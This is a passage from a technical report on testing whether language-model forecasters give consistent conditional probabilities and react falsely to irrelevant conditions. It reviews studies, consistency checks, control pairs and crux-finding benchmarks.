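In the model's box, 330 of the 1,100 tickets (30%) have a cut. These include 114 of the 300 tickets with a Nordic win (38%) and 216 of the other 800 (27%). Each of the model's prices therefore matches a share of tickets in this box, so any bet at those prices breaks even on average over all the tickets. A combination of such bets also breaks even on average, so it can't make money on every ticket.

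The unrelated box has the same overall chances of a cut and a Nordic win, but the chance of a cut is 30% whoever wins the contest. Both boxes are consistent, because the numbers in each fit together as the rules of probability require. Choosing the right box requires knowing a fact about the world, that a song contest has no bearing on Brazilian interest rates. A control pair adds this fact to the test.

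Someone who knows this can make money from the model on average, but not with certainty. This bettor sells a contract on a cut for $38, to be cancelled unless a Nordic country wins, and buys one for $27, to be cancelled if a Nordic country wins. If the true chance of a cut is 30% either way, the expected profit is $8 after a Nordic win and $3 otherwise, or about $4.40 overall. But the bettor loses $62 if a Nordic country wins and the bank cuts its rate, so the guaranteed profit is still zero.

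Whenever the unconditional forecast lies between the two conditional ones, as in the example, some value of P(B) makes all of them consistent. A tester who never asks for P(B) therefore can't find a contradiction. If the tester does ask and the model's answer is 50%, the weighted average of the conditional forecasts is 32.5%, which contradicts the forecast of 30%. But the check doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong. The model could remove the contradiction by changing P(B) to 3/11, which would leave the 11-point gap between the conditional forecasts unchanged.

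Existing consistency tests also tend to exclude the pairs that would reveal the fault. Paleka and colleagues filtered out unrelated questions before combining the rest. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models follow the law of total probability, using written records such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. The correct answer to each problem depends on a hidden fact, such as what is wrong with the machine. Potash kept only problems in which that fact changes the correct answer by at least 10 to 15 points, so none of them tests whether a model can ignore an irrelevant condition.

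The strongest models did well on this check. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the weighted average of its conditional answers by 1.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. Forecasting questions may be harder, but if the best models are about as consistent on them, the check will rarely catch their false links.

Consistency checks can still help find bad answers. In each of Potash's seven models, larger contradictions went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because when two routes to the same probability give different answers, at least one must be wrong.

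### Contradictions without a false link

A model can also have the opposite fault, passing the control pair but giving inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it gives a 30% chance of a rate cut with no condition, and the same chance given a Nordic win or no Nordic win. Its branch gap is zero, so it passes the control pair. In another conversation, it gives an 80% chance that the bank will not cut. A bettor can sell $100 contracts on both outcomes at those prices, collecting $110 and paying out only $100.

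A consistency check also catches the model that answers 30% to the question alone and 36% in both Eurovision branches. Suppose a bettor buys a contract on a rate cut for $30 and sells two for $36 each, one valid only if a Nordic country wins and the other only if none does. One of the two sales is always cancelled, so the bettor makes $6 whatever happens. The model's answers are therefore inconsistent for every value of P(B), even though the branch gap is zero.

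Consistency checks also miss a model that ignores relevant conditions, such as a Mexican rate cut, so the tester still needs linked pairs.

| Fault | Consistency check | Branch gap on control pairs | Branch gap on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false link whose probabilities fit together | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Chances of a cut and no cut that add up to 110% | Caught | Missed | Missed |
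| Any added assumption raises the forecast by 6 points | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The model ignores a relevant condition | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A reliable conditional forecaster has to pass all three tests. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies three of their rules, including the law of total probability. But it would fail the rule in the betting example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

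### What enforcing consistency can repair

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses contradictions between forecasts to correct them. GPT-5.1 with web search first forecasts each question. Another model then writes related questions, such as the opposite question or a version with a higher threshold, and GPT-5.1 forecasts those too. Finally, a smaller model trained for this task reads all the forecasts and their reasoning and revises the probabilities together.

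On 1,587 test questions from *ForecastBench*, the average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and measures of contradiction fell by 82% to 90%. The gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from reading the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed the contradiction penalty from training, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, about the same as the 9.3% with the penalty. It improved by only 2.7% when they removed the reasoning instead.

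This method could repair the model whose probabilities for a cut and no cut add up to 110%. It handles opposites, sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen, and events that imply one another. It doesn't handle conditional probabilities, so it has no rule connecting the two Eurovision branches.

A simpler method changes the forecasts only as much as needed to satisfy the rules. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate given a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The smallest correction makes both 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

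The same correction does not remove the false link. If the model's forecast for a Nordic win is 3/11, its forecasts are already consistent and don't change. If it is 50%, the smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, raises the unconditional forecast from 30% to 31.7% and lowers the branches from 38% and 27% to 37.2% and 26.2%, which leaves the gap between them at 11 points.

Enforcing one rule can also make violations of other rules worse. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaces GPT-4o mini's answers with the prices that a bettor's trades would produce. After four rounds of enforcing the rule about opposites, the average violation of that rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But the average violation of the rule in the betting example rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. A version based on the law of total probability improved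 the score to 0.173, but across all versions they found no reliable gain in accuracy.

Asking about related events in one prompt is an easier way to avoid contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. A model that forecasts both Eurovision branches together could likewise give consistent forecasts, but this could happen whether or not the forecasts contained a false gap between the branches.

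To remove the gap, these methods would need an extra rule that the forecast must be the same in both branches, and someone who knows the events are unrelated would have to supply it. Yuan and colleagues suggest training a model to identify which events are related, but that model could have the same false links. Their system's written reasoning may be more promising, because a second model might detect an invented chain of events from Eurovision to the central bank. They have not tested this on conditional forecasts.

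## How far do irrelevant facts move models, and why?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on pairs of unrelated forecasting questions. The closest evidence comes from studies that added an irrelevant or nearly irrelevant fact to other tasks, such as assessing a patient or predicting a die roll. Models mostly ignored clearly uninformative additions, such as a case number, but many reacted to additions that resembled evidence. A condition about Eurovision falls between these, so the studies don't settle how a model would treat it.

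Some explanations for false sensitivity have more support than others. Experiments show that models identify causes in data that contain none, and that irrelevant text can affect them more when it shares a subject with the question. There is only indirect support for the idea that models treat a condition as relevant because someone stated it. Models may also generate stories that connect unrelated events while they reason, but the idea that these stories cause false gaps is still conjecture.

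### Experiments that found little movement

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had models estimate the probability that an intensive care patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. This is a yes-or-no forecast, but it relies on medical records instead of news. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B received a patient's earlier condition, its own earlier estimate and an update on the patient's breathing. Zeng and Zhang wrote eight versions of the update for each of 4,545 points in the records.

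One version added a statement that there were no new measurements, and the model's estimates did not change. Another repeated the old measurements, which changed 3% of the estimates and moved them by 0.7 points on average. But new measurements that were slightly worse, such as 4 more breaths a minute and a fall of 2 percentage points in blood oxygen, raised the model's estimate by an average of 16.4 points, and much worse ones raised it by 45.2 points.

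This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the model was told that nothing had changed rather than given an irrelevant fact. The equivalent for the Brazilian question would be to remind a model of its 30% forecast, report that there was no news and ask whether to revise the number. The model could repeat 30% without judging whether anything was relevant. Zeng and Zhang also turned off random sampling, so the model couldn't give different answers to identical prompts as it did in Jhang's experiment.

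The earlier estimate may also have kept the answer from changing. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang raised the earlier estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% and changed nothing else, including the patient's data. The new estimate rose by 26.2 points. A model that depends this much on a number in its prompt will seem stable whenever that number stays the same.

In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) used a fact that really was irrelevant. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 which of two patients a hospital should treat first. In the version they used for their controls, treatment had an 85% chance of working for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Person A's expected benefit was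 greater by about 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 of these years. Each model divided a probability of 1 between the patients to show how strongly it recommended each, then answered again after seeing one more sentence about them.

In the controls, the extra sentence gave one patient an odd case number and the other an even one. Gibson and colleagues tested both arrangements. They also tried a sentence saying there was no further clinical information, and an exact repeat of the case. None of these changed any model's average recommendation by a statistically significant amount, whether or not the model could see its first answer.

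The two arrangements of odd and even numbers resemble the branches of a control pair because they are equally long and differ only in an irrelevant detail. But the model is making a recommendation, not predicting an event. The controls also used a single medical case, so they are equivalent to one control pair with many runs and provide little evidence about how the same models would treat other irrelevant facts. Based on pilot runs, 20 answers should measure GPT-5-mini's average shift to within 1.0 to 1.4 points, which is enough to detect a large false shift but might miss a shift of 1 point.

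### Experiments that found movement

Facts about the patients' lives had a much larger effect in the same study. When the extra sentence described Person B as a primary caregiver and Person A as having no dependents, GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to Person B in 81% of runs. It switched in 64% of runs when the sentence described Person B as coming from a lower-income background. The instructions had told the models to focus on clinical considerations.

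Many people would say that a caregiver should be treated first, so these facts are less clearly irrelevant than a case number. A model that gives them weight has failed to ignore a consideration when asked to, which is a different fault from seeing a link between unrelated events. Few people would accept the patients' sex as a reason to treat one of them first, and it produced no meaningful shift in any of the four models.

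Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two older OpenAI models on questions with known answers. The models answered each question and stated their confidence in the answer. The researchers then added a passage that supported the answer to a different question from the same collection. The table gives the average results, with 200 questions from each collection for GPT-4o:

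| Model | Questions | Confidence, no passage | Confidence, irrelevant passage | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arithmetic | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | Science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
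| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

On science and trivia, GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence fell by about as much as its accuracy. The passages had made its answers worse, so its lower confidence was appropriate. GPT-4o's confidence also fell, by 6.4 points on science and 3.7 on trivia, but its accuracy hardly changed. This drop is closer to false sensitivity, because the passages affected its stated probability much more than its answers.

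Kim and colleagues then took the irrelevant passages from a more distant field. They paired science and trivia questions with explanations of arithmetic problems, and arithmetic problems with trivia passages. Confidence and accuracy moved part of the way back to their levels without any passage, so irrelevant text from the same field had affected the models more than irrelevant text from a distant one.

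The comparison is imperfect because an explanation of an arithmetic problem differs from a science passage in form as well as subject. The task also differs from forecasting because these models reported confidence in answers they chose themselves, and a model may become less confident because it has chosen a different answer. In a forecast, only the probability can change, since the event is fixed.

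Economic forecasts are closer to the Brazilian example. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) had three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) forecast American interest rates, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. Each prompt gave the latest figures for all three variables and told the model not to use any other knowledge from after a cutoff date, which in the main test was three years before the date of the figures. For each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, the researchers collected 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the date changed to 15 February 2030.

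A model that followed the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts for both dates. None of the three models passed this test for any of the three variables, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the prompt gave the true date of November 2008, the models usually treated the figures as the start of a recession, and their forecasts were lower than when the same figures were dated 2030.

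The models failed to disregard a relevant fact, so this failure is not false sensitivity. "November 2008" is strong evidence about the American economy to a model that has read about the financial crisis. The test was designed to detect this kind of leak, which would make a model look better at forecasting past events than it will be at forecasting future ones.

A supporting check in the same paper is more relevant to control pairs. Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and varied only the future date in the prompt, as far as 2035. The models had no news from 2029 or 2033, so the same figures should lead to nearly the same forecast in either year. They checked 45 combinations of a model, a variable and a set of figures.

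In 10 of the 45 combinations, at least a tenth of the comparisons between dates had a p-value of 0.001 or less. Chance alone would produce a difference that large at most once in a thousand comparisons. Seven of the ten were from Qwen3 Instruct, three were from DeepSeek-V3.1, and none were from Kimi-K2 Instruct. In two of the Qwen3 combinations, the growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt, even though growth over a full year should have little to do with the season.

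Of these studies' tests, this check may come closest to measuring false sensitivity in a forecast. The effect was mostly modest. In six of the ten combinations, swapping one future date for another changed the forecasts less than swapping the true date for 2030. In one of those six, much of the difference came from refusals to forecast. A test with 100 answers per prompt can also detect differences too small to matter. And adding a date to a prompt is different from adding an unrelated event, which the model must consider and then set aside.

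In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested models on events that are independent by construction. They gave 11 open models a text about rolling a fair die and measured the probability that the models assigned to each number as the next word. In one version, the text first reported an earlier roll and stated that it had no bearing on the new one.

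Every face of the die should have the same probability. The researchers recorded the error for the face whose predicted probability was furthest from the correct value. For the base models, which had no training in following instructions, this error averaged 11 percentage points with no earlier roll and 21 points with one. Adding an earlier roll increased the error in all 11 models. Depending on the model and the number, the predictions either clustered around the earlier result or avoided it.

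Some models made this error even though they answered direct questions about the probabilities correctly. In a multiple-choice question about a four-sided die that had just landed on 1, Llama 3 70B chose a wrong answer only 1% of the time. When it completed a text about the same situation, its probabilities were off by as much as 21 points. A model may therefore answer correctly that two events are independent but still link them when it produces a number.

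This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. The probability of the next word in a story also differs from a forecast that a model states on request.

### Why the results differ

Newer models are probably less affected by irrelevant information. Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant passages reduced GPT-4o's confidence on science and trivia questions by less than half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Gibson and colleagues ran brief trials, which they describe as exploratory, of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used caregiving and income, the two facts that had the largest effects in their main experiment, and none of the three models shifted.

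But size alone doesn't seem to help. Mondal and colleagues found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at ignoring the earlier die roll. In the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, six recent small models also reacted strongly to the irrelevant decision costs.

Irrelevant facts also have less effect when the prompt contains strong evidence. When Gibson and colleagues increased Person A's expected advantage from 0.5 to 1.25 years, the social facts generally had less effect, and in early trials with an advantage of 5 years, they had almost none. Forecasting questions rarely come with such decisive evidence. A model asked about Brazil's June meeting has to weigh many weak considerations, so an irrelevant fact may influence its forecast more easily. If so, false sensitivity should be worst on the questions where the model is least sure, which a tester could check by grouping control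 pairs by the unconditional forecast.

Strong evidence is not always enough, however. The text about the die settled the correct probabilities completely, and the models still went wrong.

The text added to the prompt probably explains more of the disagreement than either the model or the task. The medical allocation study is the best evidence, because it held the model and task constant. The same four models saw case numbers and social facts in the same place in the same kind of prompt, and only the social facts moved them. The placebo articles in Lu and Zhang's experiment also fit the pattern. They raised the average forecast, perhaps because balanced articles on a question's topic look like evidence even if they favour neither answer.

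A test that uses only lottery draws as conditions would probably understate most models' false sensitivity, because a lottery number is as easy to dismiss as a case number.

### Shared subject matter

Irrelevant text from the same field is harder to ignore, perhaps partly because language models learn which words tend to appear together, and related words raise each other's probability whether or not the facts are connected.

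*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* offers direct evidence that this association can lead models to prefer a word that makes no sense. The experiment compared sentences describing an unlikely but possible event with sentences describing an impossible one. In the hardest cases, the word that made the event impossible was related to the rest of the sentence, while the word that kept it possible was not. The models gave the related word the higher probability more than half the time in both languages tested.

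This and the results of Kim and colleagues give the explanation reasonable experimental support, though none of it comes from forecasts. If the explanation is right, the false gap should be larger for the condition about a Swedish banknote than for the one about Eurovision, because the banknote question also concerns a central bank.

Association doesn't predict the direction of the gap. Both branches of the banknote question mention a central bank, so the association should affect both. A gap requires the model to respond differently to "announces a new design" and "does not announce a new design". One guess is that a sentence in which something happens makes a model more likely to predict that other things will happen.

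### Seeing a pattern in coincidences

Psychologists have long known that people see causes in data that contain none. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard experiment on this bias to language models. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. The treatment never made a difference. In one example, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't, so the branch gap in the data is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

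The models rated each treatment from 0, for no effect, to 100, for totally effective. A rating of 50 meant "quite effective". The correct rating was always 0, but over ten runs of each scenario the models answered as follows:

| Model | Average rating | Share of scenarios rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some of the lists used real medicines, and others used invented names such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder". The models rated the invented treatments no lower than the real ones, and if anything slightly higher, so they were not just repeating what they had learned about real medicines.

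These results show that the models gave wrong ratings, but not how well they used the data, because the study included no treatments that worked. To take invented numbers, a model that rates a useless treatment at 75 might rate a useful one at 95, in which case it uses the data but misuses the scale, or also at 75, in which case it ignores the data. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers such as 0, and suggest adding treatments with positive and negative effects. Linked pairs solve the same problem in a forecasting test.

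*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* attributes models' spurious inferences to this tendency in its title. Applying the idea to a control pair requires a further assumption. A forecasting prompt contains no list of past cases, so the model would have to find coincidences in what it learned during training.

Such coincidences are easy to find. Finland, Norway and Sweden won Eurovision in 2006, 2009 and 2012, and Brazil's central bank cut its rate in each of those years. A model that recalled only these three years might raise its forecast of a cut after a Nordic win, even though Nordic countries also won in 2013 and 2015, when the bank was raising its rate. Experiments suggest that models have this weakness, but it is unknown whether they make such selective comparisons when forecasting, or whether doing so causes false branch gaps.

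### Assuming that a stated condition matters

A model may also react to a condition because it takes the questioner's mentioning it as a sign that the condition matters. People did so in the experiments by Schwarz and colleagues.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* supports a similar conclusion, since people expect the two halves of an "if" sentence to be connected. Most people would object to the sentence "If a Nordic country wins Eurovision, Brazil's central bank will cut its rate", even if they thought a cut was likely anyway. A model trained on human writing might lower its forecast because the sentence is odd, or it might treat the question as a sign that the questioner knows of a connection and try to supply one.

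Either response, like implied relevance in general, would more easily explain a shift from the unconditional forecast than a gap between the branches. The evidence also concerns people's judgements of sentences, which are very different from a model's forecast of an event.

Gibson and colleagues propose a version of this explanation for language models, in which asking a question again with one new fact suggests that the fact should change the answer. They compare this to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the host's choice of door to open carries information.

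Their strongest evidence comes from testing the same case within one conversation and across two. When GPT-5-mini's first answer was still in the conversation, adding the sentence about caregiving increased the share of runs favouring Person B by 81 percentage points. When the model received the longer version of the case in a new conversation, the increase was only 2.5 points. The social facts were the same, so the earlier conversation must have caused most of the effect.

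Other results make this interpretation less certain. Across the four models and eight social facts, 16 of the 32 comparisons between asking the questions in one conversation and in two showed a significant difference. In 11 of those 16, the shift towards Person B was larger when the model could see its first answer. It was smaller in the other five, four of which came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A visible first answer can also affect the second in other ways. Robinson found that earlier answers exaggerated the links in simulated survey data.

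The case numbers are an even bigger problem for this explanation. They were also new information in a repeated question, but no model reacted to them, so the models can't have assumed that every added fact was relevant. The request may still prompt a model to use a fact, but only if the model sees some reason to, which loaded wording may provide. When the description of Person B changed from a minority background to a marginalised one, GPT-5-mini's rate of switching to Person B rose from 61% to 92%. But the model may simply have been complying with an apparent wish to favour Person B.

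A more direct test of implied relevance would compare a condition that an analyst picked with one that a program drew at random. Until someone runs that test on forecasts, the interpretation remains plausible but has only indirect support.

### Inventing a connecting story

A model that reasons before answering can link almost any two facts with a chain of events. For example, a Nordic win might lead to parties across Scandinavia, which raise demand for Brazilian coffee. Higher exports strengthen Brazil's currency, which lowers import prices and inflation and allows the central bank to cut its rate. Each step sounds possible, so the story may seem to justify a higher forecast for a rate cut.

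Even if every step were real, the correct adjustment would be tiny. Suppose that B affects A only through a middle event M, and that M contains everything B can tell us about A. Then:

P(A|B) − P(A|not B) = [P(M|B) − P(M|not B)] × [P(A|M) − P(A|not M)]

The gap across the whole chain is the product of the gaps at each step. The coffee story has four steps, from the win to coffee demand, the currency, inflation and the rate cut. If each event raised the probability of the next by 20 percentage points, which is generous, the branch gap would be 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 points. To justify the invented 11-point gap, each event would have to raise the probability of the next by about 58 points.

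A model could therefore invent the story and still give nearly the same forecast in both branches, provided it discounted each step properly. It would show false sensitivity only if it treated a long chain of weak links as one strong link. This is a plausible mistake, because adding detail can make a story more persuasive while making it less likely.

The existing evidence shows that models can give a fitting explanation for a doubtful number, but not that the explanation produced the number. Eliseev and Seleznev asked models for an explanation before the forecast. With the 2008 date, the models described an approaching recession and forecast lower values than they did for 2030. The explanation and the forecast changed together, but the date was informative, so the same might not happen with an irrelevant condition.

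In an example from Mondal and colleagues, a model used reasoning to defend an answer rather than to reach it. They gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers and let it complete a reply about a worker called Sam. The model picked anxiety, saying it was the most common of the three, but then calculated 10.5% for anxiety and 14.6% for burnout. One example can't show how often this happens.

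Irrelevant material can change a model's probability even when the model writes no explanation first. Mondal and colleagues measured the die-roll probabilities directly from the model's predictions for the next word, before it could write anything. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested also reacted without reasoning first. Writing an explanation doesn't always create a false link, either. Gibson and colleagues asked for a brief explanation with every recommendation, and the case numbers had no systematic effect.

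A tester could check whether stories cause the gaps by running the same control pairs with and without written reasoning. If they do, the gaps should be larger with reasoning and concentrated in answers that describe a connection. Their direction should also match the story, so an answer that mentions coffee exports and a stronger currency should give a higher probability of a rate cut. If the gaps are just as large in answers that describe Eurovision as irrelevant to Brazil, something other than stories must be causing them.

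## What does a failed test say about a forecaster's reliability?

Nobody needs to know how a Nordic win at Eurovision affects Brazilian interest rates. A failed control pair matters only if it gives users a reason to doubt the conditional forecasts they do need, such as the chance of a Brazilian cut after a Mexican one. The argument that it does has five steps:

1. The condition carries no information worth counting about the target question.
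2. The forecasts in the two branches differ by more than noise and the tolerance can explain.
3. Something other than evidence therefore moved the forecast.
4. The same influence acts on conditions that matter, where no known answer exposes it.
5. The model's other conditional forecasts therefore contain errors of a similar size.

### Where the argument is weakest

The condition is certainly irrelevant for a lottery draw, but for Eurovision that is a matter of judgement. Using many pairs makes the judgement safer, because the reviewers would have to miss a link in many of them, not just one.

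It takes repeated runs to show that a gap exceeds noise, especially for agents that do their own research. Liptay and colleagues ran an Opus 4.6 agent on 200 hard questions, and its answers varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 8 points, so even with ten runs per branch, the gap would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

If those two claims hold, something other than evidence moved the forecast. The weakest step is extending this finding to conditions that matter, because whether it extends depends on what moved the forecast. If the model reacts to shared vocabulary, its errors should be worse on real pairs, which nearly always share some. If it invents a connection only when it has no better information, it might not invent one when the condition has an obvious connection to the question. Gibson and colleagues found that irrelevant social facts had less effect when the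 medical evidence was strong, which suggests that control pairs could overstate the problem.

The errors that experts find in real forecasts also look different. For Liptay and colleagues, human forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts and judged that 24 contained significant errors of strategic reasoning, such as misreading leaders' incentives or sticking too closely to base rates. In one case, the agent gave Brazil's lower house a 30% chance of passing an environmental bill by the end of 2025. The bill passed. The agent had overlooked that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, which gave the government a reason to hurry. A second run found the summit but still answered only 35%. The agent's mistake was to react too little to a relevant event, rather than too much to an irrelevant one. But the reviewers were looking for serious mistakes and would probably have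 missed a false shift of 5 points.

Researchers could use linked pairs whose correct forecasts follow from logic to test whether the influence that causes false gaps on unrelated questions also distorts forecasts on linked ones. It does if the models with the largest false gaps also make the largest errors on the linked pairs. No published study appears to have tried this.

A more modest argument avoids the problem. If a model often produces gaps of 8 points for irrelevant conditions, a gap of 8 points is weak evidence that a new condition is relevant. This argument assumes only that other irrelevant conditions behave like the ones in the test, and it still means that the model is harder to use for finding out which conditions matter.

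### A small cost in accuracy

Suppose the true chance of a Brazilian cut is 30% whoever wins Eurovision. The model's forecast is 8 points too high after a Nordic win, which has a 27% chance, and 3 points too low otherwise. On average, the false link adds this much to its Brier score:

0.27 × 0.08² + 0.73 × 0.03² = 0.0024

More generally, if the weighted average of the two branches is correct, a false gap *g* adds *q*(1 − *q*)*g*², where *q* is the probability of the condition.

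Liptay and colleagues' benchmark, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions and can detect a score difference of 0.004 between two models. A model could have an 11-point false gap on every question and stay below that limit, because the gap would add only 0.0024. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a difference of 0.0024 would take about 4,000 questions. A false gap of 5.6 points adds only 0.0006, which would take about 60,000 questions to detect.

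The agents' scores on BTF-2 differed by much more than 0.0024. Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143, GPT-5.4 0.151 and Grok 4.20 Beta 0.165, so adding 0.0024 to any one of these scores would not change the ranking. The Brier score squares errors, so a few large misses can raise it substantially. Liptay and colleagues point out that a forecaster can improve its score by 0.010 by being 10 points closer on every question or 50 points closer on one question in 25.

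Calibration checks can miss the fault too. They group questions by forecast and compare each group's forecast with the share that resolved Yes. If false shifts go up as often as down, the group forecast at 50% includes some questions that should be at 45% and others that should be at 55%, and about half the group still resolves Yes.

### A much larger cost when searching for cruxes

A program that searches for cruxes can test hundreds of conditions and keep the ones with the largest gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tests 1,000 conditions for one target question. Twenty have a real link that justifies a gap of 10 points, and the other 980 are irrelevant. The model's false gaps, which add to any real gap, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The program averages enough runs to remove the noise, then keeps every condition with a gap of at least 10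 points in either direction.

A false gap of 10 points is 1.79 standard deviations from zero. Gaps at least that large occur 7.4% of the time, so about 73 of the 980 irrelevant conditions pass. Only about 10 of the 20 real cruxes pass, because the false part of each gap lowers it as often as it raises it. The final list has about 83 conditions, and only 12% are real cruxes.

| Smallest gap the program keeps | False cruxes | Real cruxes | Share that are real |
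|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 364 | 16 | 4% |
| 10 points | 73 | 10 | 12% |
| 15 points | 7 | 4 | About a third |

A stricter cut-off makes the list more reliable but loses most of the real cruxes. At a noise level of 5 points, using only one run per branch raises the number of false cruxes that pass the 10-point cut-off from 73 to about 262.

The false cruxes on the list also reduce accuracy more than an average irrelevant condition does, because the program selected them for their large gaps. For conditions with a 50% chance, a typical false gap adds 0.0008 to the Brier score, but false gaps that pass the 10-point cut-off add 0.0038 on average.

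The trouble comes partly from the model and partly from the rarity of real cruxes. If an analyst has good grounds to think a single condition has a 50% chance of being a real crux, and the same model then gives a gap of at least 10 points, the chance rises to 87%. The program's conditions start at 2%, so a gap of that size raises the chance to only 12%. Small improvements in the model still help a great deal. Halving the standard deviation of the false gaps to 2.8 points would reduce the program's false cruxes at the 10-point cut-off to less than one on average.

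### How well do models find cruxes?

*CruxBench*, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests whether models can propose useful cruxes. It has 293 target questions from Polymarket, excluding sport, crypto and weather. For each question, the researchers chose a window of up to 30 days and gave eight models the same news articles, up to ten, from before the window. Without searching the web, each model proposed one crux that should resolve within the window. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used a news archive to determine whether and when each crux had resolved.

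The score measures how far the market price of the target question moved. If *p* is the average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and *p′* the average in the 24 hours after, the score in bits is:

*p′* log₂(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *p′*) log₂[(1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)]

A rise from 30% to 38% scores 0.021 bits, and a fall from 30% to 27% scores 0.003 bits. If the rise has a 27% chance and the fall a 73% chance, the average score is 0.008 bits, which is the value of information calculated earlier from both Eurovision branches. Only one branch of a crux happens, so the value of a single crux can't be measured this way. But if market prices are well calibrated, the average score over many cruxes estimates their average value. Cruxes that the resolver could not settle score zero.

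| Source of the crux | Average score in bits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
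| Random time in the window | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best time, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than a random time, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for having run eight tests. At a market price of 50%, 0.016 bits corresponds to a move of about 7 percentage points, while a random time gives about 5. More capable models tended to score higher, and the correlation between the score and Epoch AI's index of general capability was 0.90. Dai and colleagues left out the newest models because their training data might include the outcomes.

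The random time acts as a negative control. It uses the same questions, prices and windows but no crux, so its 0.007 bits must come from other news and ordinary trading. Opus 4.6's cruxes had 0.016 bits of movement, but nearly half of that could be expected without them. The control is imperfect because cruxes resolve at deadlines and after announcements, not at random hours. A closer match would measure the price of an unrelated market at the time a crux resolved, which would be a control pair built from market data.

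A low-scoring crux doesn't prove that a model sees a false link. One target question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when two arrests raised the market price from about 24% to 43%. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, and this crux scored 0.002 bits. Both cruxes were linked to the target question. Many other cruxes scored low because the event didn't occur in time, and 64.2% of all cruxes resolved No for that reason.

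A high score doesn't prove that a link is real either. Another target question was whether the K-pop group NewJeans, then in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3 70B generated a vague question about whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. It scored 0.502 bits because it resolved on the day the group announced its return. Opus 4.6's more specific question, about an appeal against a court ruling, scored 0.054 bits.

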